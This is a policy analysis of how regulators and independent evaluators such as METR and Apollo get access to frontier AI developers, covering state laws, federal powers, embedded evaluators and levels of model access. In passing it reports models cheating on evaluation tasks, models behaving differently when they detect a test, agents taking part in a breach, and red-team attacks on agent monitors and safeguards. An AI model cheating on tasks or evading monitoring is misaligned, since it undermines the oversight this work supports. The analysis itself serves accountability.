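California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

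The office therefore sees what the company writes about its models, but the Act doesn't let the office's staff test a model or question an engineer. A company that fails to report, or that makes a false statement about its risks, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The Act doesn't provide for inspections, so it has no penalty for refusing one. It does protect employees who report a serious danger, so some information can get out without the company's consent.

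*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so the law aims to produce evidence for later laws. It lets companies design their own safeguards and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper pointed out that verification is the weaker half, and the Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

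The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes how a company might satisfy such a law without revealing much. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and he regards the framework as the version for the law and the policy as the real one. A company may have an innocent reason to promise less in a legal document than it aims for internally, but an official who receives only documents can't check which one the engineers follow.

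New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Faster reporting helps officials react, but it still depends on the company to notice an incident and describe it accurately.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual third-party audits. A company that shuts its auditor out can't produce the required audit, so it has a reason not to refuse access. However, if the company chooses its own auditor, it can replace one who asks for too much with one who asks for less. US securities law addresses the same problem in financial audits partly by having the PCAOB inspect the auditors. States that rely on AI audits may eventually need someone to inspect AI auditors too.

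### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has the broadest existing federal power to obtain documents from AI companies. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three larger technology companies about their investments and partnerships. It can also issue civil investigative demands, a kind of administrative subpoena, when it suspects a violation.

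As with other administrative subpoenas, a company that refuses an FTC subpoena faces penalties only if it then disobeys a court order. The FTC's mandate also limits what it can ask. It can investigate whether a developer misled customers about safety, but it has no general duty to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

A lawsuit could give a US government deeper access to a frontier developer than any reporting law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal messages and sworn testimony through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. A judge can penalize a company that withholds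 it. But this access comes only after the harm and covers only what is relevant to the state's claims.

### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. In 2024, under earlier names, they carried out their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 percent of non-expert-level cyber tasks and 36 percent of apprentice-level ones. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, it gave answers it should have withheld.

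Testing can also continue after a release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and kept testing it after launch. It found two new security flaws, which it first thought an attacker couldn't use. After more analysis, CAISI's testers combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

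A company can legally decline to submit its next model to either institute. If HSF Kramer is right about export controls, a developer that stayed out of the June 2026 executive order's framework could be penalized, but it couldn't look up the penalty in advance or challenge it as it could a fine.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this.

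The Accord lets the companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, and that the companies will meet to set their own standards. The Accord also doesn't specify what an auditor may see. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

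A signatory that shut out its auditor would break a public promise but not a law. It would risk legal action only if it told customers that an independent auditor was checking its controls when none was, which the FTC could treat as a deceptive business practice. That risk would discourage false claims about audits, but a company could avoid it by not mentioning audits at all.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

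In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

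The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. They feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators, the reverse of what a nuclear plant must do for its resident inspectors. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information.

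Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic thus specified which employees the evaluators' access is compared with, a question the nuclear rule leaves open. The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning the design of their networks.

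METR's right to publish is stronger than the early negotiations suggested. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

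Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR also has to keep the team apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports these details and says Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks.

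Anthropic admits that the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect, and the most important difference is legal. A bank examiner's agency can examine the bank without its consent, while METR has access because Anthropic signed a contract. If Anthropic limits that access, METR can tell the public, but it can't use a court order or a sales bar to force Anthropic to restore it.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

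On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms differ by organisation, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes them at length.

Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader assessment. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a second assessment planned for early 2027.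 Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A drug plant can't withhold records from the FDA because they contain trade secrets. OpenAI must also approve which staff Apollo speaks to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee with doubts about a safety test would therefore have to identify herself to OpenAI before explaining them, which she wouldn't have to do with a nuclear inspector.

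The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the findings.

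These terms fall well short of employee-equivalent access. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, makes this criticism most sharply, but the published terms support it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer. Former employees may bear a grudge, but this objection rests only on comparing a pledge with a contract.

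OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. The programme still gives outsiders more access than they had before. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had only two days on site at first, and six in total. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. Apollo's four months should let people do more of the review themselves.

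### What the proposals would add

The proposals in the table range from a bill with full text to a set of principles in an essay. The entries for the Senate draft and the reworked FRONTIER Act are based on press accounts of talks that were ongoing at the time.

| Proposal | Who gets access | To what | When | Sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and details of training, on request | Before deployment | No deployment, and a fine of at least $1 million a day |
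| Anthropic's policy framework (June 2026) | An independent evaluator | Not spelled out in The Decoder's account | Within six months of the rules taking effect, then regularly | None specific to refusal; penalties for false statements and a power to block risky models |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft (September 2026) | In dispute | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Before release | None reported; a power to block unsafe models |
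| Reworked FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Auditors | Use of AI to build new models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Government or government-approved testers, and embedded evaluators | Models, with employee-like access for the embedded evaluators | Risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use, and at release | None specific to refusal; a power to block training, internal use or release |

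The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to the design of US drug law. A developer that refused to hand over its materials could not lawfully deploy its system and would pay a daily fine with no upper limit. The minimum fine would take all the profit of the imaginary company from the first section, which makes $1 million a day. The bar on deployment wouldn't cover models kept for internal use, so for those the bill would rely on the fine.

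Under this bill, labs would send the materials to officials, who wouldn't need to enter a lab. The Department of Energy would then have to guard the weights of several competing companies. The department has long protected nuclear weapons secrets, but a single store of the world's most capable models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

Anthropic published a framework before its October 2026 draft bill. The framework would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use ratings and assignments to stop them from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The ban on financial ties presumably doesn't cover the evaluator's fee, since otherwise someone other than the developer would have to pay it.

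The Senate draft comes from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a model's release, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers work with government experts. Because this was unresolved, the draft left open how the government would learn which models to block.

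A fixed testing period would at least settle the timing. In September, opponents blocked a bill that would have given an AI Safety Board 45 days of access to a model before its release.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one of them would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator extended the period, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait is meant to give people time to study the new model. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version. Even 90 days might be short for a thorough examination, since Transluce has six weeks for its first, narrow assessment at OpenAI and Apollo has four months.

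Amodei's plan would go further than the Senate draft by letting the authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. But the authorities would act when a model posed an unacceptable risk or failed to meet safety standards, and a company that refused tests would deprive them of the evidence. The FDA had a similar problem before 2012, and the EU AI Office has it now. The law could fix this by requiring developers to prove that they met the standards, since a developer that refused testing would then fail by default.

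### The case against these proposals

Some critics worry that the largest companies would control the rules. The embedded evaluators are the best evidence for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose who would assess them and on what terms. Experts told Reuters that without legislation or agreed standards, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. Evaluators may also hope for more work from the companies they assess. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, although few evaluators could refuse such an offer.

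This is as much a reason to pass a stronger law as to oppose one. Legislators could have an agency assign evaluators, as Anthropic proposed in June, or send in its own staff. They would also have to stop companies from shaping the law itself. Anthropic, for example, is a leading developer and the source of two of the proposals in the table.

Others object that inspection rules favour established companies because small ones can't afford to comply. Existing laws largely avoid this problem by setting thresholds. If six evaluators cost $500,000 each a year, including equipment and supervision, the $3 million total would be 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's fullest duties. The Senate draft would apply only to the most capable models, and Amodei's principles only to companies at or near the frontier. A delay could cost far more than the evaluators, especially if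 it gave a competitor abroad time to catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

The hardest dispute in Congress concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that preemption should be "surgical", covering only the safety functions the federal law itself performs. Amodei's November essay proposes making federal law mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

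Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, published in October 2025, responds to a proposal from Dean Ball and Anton Leicht. They had urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI, because they expected public concern to shift to jobs and children. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, answered that supporters of a ban on state AI laws couldn't even get 50 votes in the Senate, and that advocates should offer preemption only on the specific issues a federal law covered. Narrow preemption is better for access to labs, because state laws provide reports and audits, and a federal law that overrode them without giving inspectors access would leave outsiders knowing less than they do today.

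Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. thezvi supports risk reports, audits and embedded evaluators but doubts that any of them has "teeth", since a determined company could game the reports and ignore the audits. A ban would still require some form of access so that inspectors could check whether companies were complying.

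### What the new Congress changes

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that the current Congress has not passed, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Senate draft will lose some influence because Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed her own framework and would be the natural successor to Cruz. In the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement,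 in which AI systems help to build their successors. These details come from a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Democratic majorities are too small to pass such a bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both houses. Some Republicans may help. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members and three co-chairs, including a Republican, and it plans to advance AI bills and look into the causes of AI incidents. However, the caucus is informal and can't compel a company to answer it.

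The quickest change may come from congressional committees, whose new Democratic chairs will be able to subpoena documents and testimony from AI companies without passing a law. Senator Ed Markey has suggested there will be many subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues expect Democrats to investigate topics including how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A company that refuses risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. Companies would also have less protection for trade secrets than in the EU, because nobody can sue members of Congress for revealing them at a hearing.

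It isn't clear which committees would do the work. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and won attorney general offices in five more states, so companies may face more laws like SB 53 and more officials willing to sue under them.

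## What would an inspector at a frontier lab need to see?

An inspector who entered an AI developer's office would learn little unless she could also use the company's systems, read its records and question its staff. A drug inspector can see a dirty mixing tank, and a mine inspector can see coal dust on the floor, but an inspector at an AI developer would mostly see people at computers. The models run on servers that may be in another state and belong to another company, and a rack of servers looks the same whatever model it is running.

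Without those rights, an inspector would start from a weak position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, argues that the kind of investigation possible depends first on the investigator's access. Its typical example of someone with the least access is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident, sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and needs the developer's cooperation for anything more.

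### What there is to examine

| What to examine | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Models in internal use | What the company's best systems can do before the public sees them |
| Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training | When a dangerous ability or habit first appeared |
| Weights | What the model can do without its safeguards, and whether it is the one the company actually uses |
| Logs of training and of AI agents' actions | What models did when nobody was testing them |
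| Test results, including unfavourable ones | Whether the company reported the tests that went badly |
| Safety procedures as practised | Whether staff follow the written rules |
| Computing use | Whether the company ran training or tests that it has not mentioned |
| Staff | What the records mean and which ones are missing |

An inspector would need to see internal models first because developers have them long before anyone else. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement.

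METR's review of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, gives an idea of what outsiders miss. METR spent 11 weeks estimating how much faster the company's models were improving than before October 2025. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR, which also had results from unreleased models, estimated 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two estimates are compatible. But someone looking only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then gone back to its old rate, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

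METR also had figures on computing use, and it was confident that Anthropic had not sped up simply by increasing its training compute faster than before. An inspector could use the same records to find unreported tests. If a developer reported one good result but its computing logs showed twenty attempts, the inspector would know to ask for the results of the other nineteen.

Written safety procedures can differ from daily practice. Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An official who had read only a description of the filters would have had no reason to suspect this.

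Inspectors can learn still more by trying to defeat a safeguard. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

An inspector would also need to check what staff say. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

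### What each level of access can establish

Until a few years ago, outside tests of private models consisted almost entirely of asking them questions. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. They described several levels of access, and later researchers have mostly used the same names for them.

*Querying the model*, or black-box access, means sending it inputs and studying its outputs. An evaluator can show that a model is able to give a dangerous answer by getting one, but showing that it can't is much harder. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 10,000 attempts, she has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one in 1,000 attempts and needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. A popular chatbot could receive 30,000 questions within minutes.

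Casper and colleagues also point out that an evaluator who can only send queries can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A refusal may come from a filter that the company, or someone who stole the model, could switch off.

*Seeing some of its internal states*, or grey-box access, might include seeing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use these probabilities to calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each successive word of a harmful four-word answer, the probability of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This takes a single query, but it works only for an answer whose wording the evaluator has thought of.

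*White-box access* lets an evaluator examine and modify the whole model, including its weights and internal calculations. She can compute how each small change to a question would affect the answer, and use this to search systematically for a question that defeats the safeguards. She can also retrain the model on extra examples (fine-tuning) to find out whether its refusals were hiding a dangerous skill. She has to choose examples that don't teach the skill themselves, or the test won't show whether the model already had it.

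Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the records of a model's development, including source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. An evaluator can use these records to trace a fault to a decision or a set of data, and to judge the quality of the company's own tests. She could not do this with access to the model alone, however complete, but she would still need the model to run her own tests. A company that provided only the records or only the model could truthfully say that it had given deep access.

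*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for querying. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that the results show how the system behaves, whatever its internal design, with less risk of a leak. It also considers when an auditor needs stronger access. Querying may be enough to find out whether a chatbot already on sale gives dangerous advice, but not what a thief could do with the weights or whether a company ignored its own test results.

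More recent work also treats time and information as parts of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that developers gave external evaluators anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With too little time, evaluators may miss a danger or be unable to rerun a faulty test that exaggerated one.

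Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. They suggest querying with minimal information might suit a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information might suit a large jump in ability, and white-box access with comprehensive information might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result. But someone has to classify the model before the evaluation, and the developer knows the most about it.

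The labels are also used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean limited access to a model's internal workings, while *AI Forensics* uses it to mean access to logs, prompts and records of what agents did, but not the weights. A company could satisfy one definition and provide nothing that the other requires. The EU's 2026 regulation avoids this problem by naming what the Commission may demand, such as weights and hosting infrastructure.

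Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so an inspector needs records of their behavior in ordinary use as well as her own test results.

### What evaluators received in 2026

In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described access beyond querying as highly limited and said outside access depended in practice on the developer's discretion. Evaluators saw much more during the year, though still at the developers' discretion. Most of the published detail comes from METR. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access and computing credits.

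For its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR measured tasks by the time a skilled person would need and estimated the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust, but an evaluator who had seen only the final scores might have reported the larger one without knowing about the cheating.

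OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account of this test. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

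METR had negotiated better terms for a pilot assessment in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. None of them had the right to approve the resulting report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that a company could withdraw without a public announcement at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact non-public details.

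METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A government inspector would have less reason to be tactful, because she could return without the company's permission.

Non-public material can lead an evaluator to reject a company's argument. In a review published in May, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. After seeing additional material, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)). In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received five passages that Anthropic had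 cut from the public version.

The public may still see little of what the evaluator saw. For METR's November review, Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Those are good reasons to keep evidence from the public and competitors, but weaker reasons to keep it from an official with a legal duty of secrecy, who could check METR's conclusions and Anthropic's redactions.

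The METR team embedded at Anthropic since October should find it easier to get answers from staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

### Six days at OpenAI

The terms of METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach are the most detailed public record of an outside investigation at a frontier lab. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's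 safeguards and of its own investigation, which a regulator would probably have wanted to examine first.

The investigators couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant outsiders couldn't test how the model would behave in a similar situation. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI provided more data on several occasions.

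On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300, and they significantly expanded and revised their report as they saw more. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. If it had held them to the original two days, their findings would have rested on the much smaller set from its search.

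The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages that agents had sent to one another and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Mine inspectors can do something similar by checking injury reports against payroll records. This kind of check works only if an inspector can get two sets of records that the company would have trouble altering consistently.

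The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It let the investigators quote the models' raw reasoning thirty times, while their private report to the company quoted it more than 100 times. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

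METR knew that an unpleasant experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

### Theft and leaks

Each person with access to a model's weights has an account that a thief could use to steal them. Lesser forms of access also carry risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator with a version that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally pass ideas between them. A government inspector who visited every lab might also pass on ideas in this way.

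Casper and colleagues describe a compromise that they call "de facto white-box" access. They say an interface could let evaluators run any process on the model, including retraining it, without letting them copy the weights. A developer that only let inspectors query its model because it feared theft would need to explain why such an interface would not work.

Companies can also have evaluators work in secure rooms and sign confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues add accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and access limited to what each evaluator's job requires. Some newer tools would let evaluators run tests on data without seeing it directly, but these are not yet efficient enough for large-scale computations. All of these safeguards take up the developer's staff time.

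Evaluators' own computers may be the easier target. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check, and attackers stole a key that gave access to METR's account for public models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, but acknowledges that some sensitive model outputs were accessible in principle. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so METR's separation of duties probably limited the damage. A government agency that examined several developers' models would attract more determined attackers.

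### Who would do the work

The Hugging Face inquiry shows why inspectors would need more than a few experts. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each. Reading all 1,300 would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 32 years of full-time work.

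The investigators used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $67,000 a day, which OpenAI supplied for free. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. A regulator would need its own computing budget and, ideally, a model from a different company.

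Anthropic has tried a similar review on itself. The Next Web reports that the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report had misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and opened by disclosing the model's own conflict of interest. An inspector could use such a review to decide where to look, but could not rely on a developer's own model to clear the developer.

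People are still the scarcest resource. METR keeps a team of six at Anthropic. A government agency that did the same at five developers would need 30 inspectors, plus managers, security staff and people to check their reports. The inspectors would have to understand how to train and attack frontier models, and the developers want to hire people with the same skills. Nonprofits compete for them too, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

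Pour Demain's figure of 160 staff for the EU is higher because the AI Office would also have to handle documents, complaints and fines. An agency could start with fewer people if it narrowed its questions, as OpenAI and METR did, but it should choose those questions itself.

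## What would an access law for frontier AI have to contain?

An agency can choose its own questions only if a statute obliges developers to answer them. Legal scholars have begun to argue for such a power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Wills (2025) and Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026) as urging AI regulators to learn from industries with on-site inspection, but finds little in their work on how inspection would operate inside a developer. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI systems, calls for giving outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and testing methods and to contest findings.

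The older inspection laws offer a precedent for almost every clause. Most of them were written for buildings and products, so each clause needs some redrafting.

### Which companies the law covers

US drug law covers places that make or hold drugs, and the EU AI Act covers companies that put models on the market. A law based on places would be hard to apply to a developer whose models run on rented servers in several states, and one based on the market would not cover a company that keeps its best model to itself. Nuclear law is a better starting point because it applies to an activity, running a reactor, whether or not anyone has bought the electricity. The equivalent activity for AI is training a very large model.

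The threshold for coverage matters too. California applies its fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would not be subject to them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proposed framework also covers companies that train very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever their revenue.

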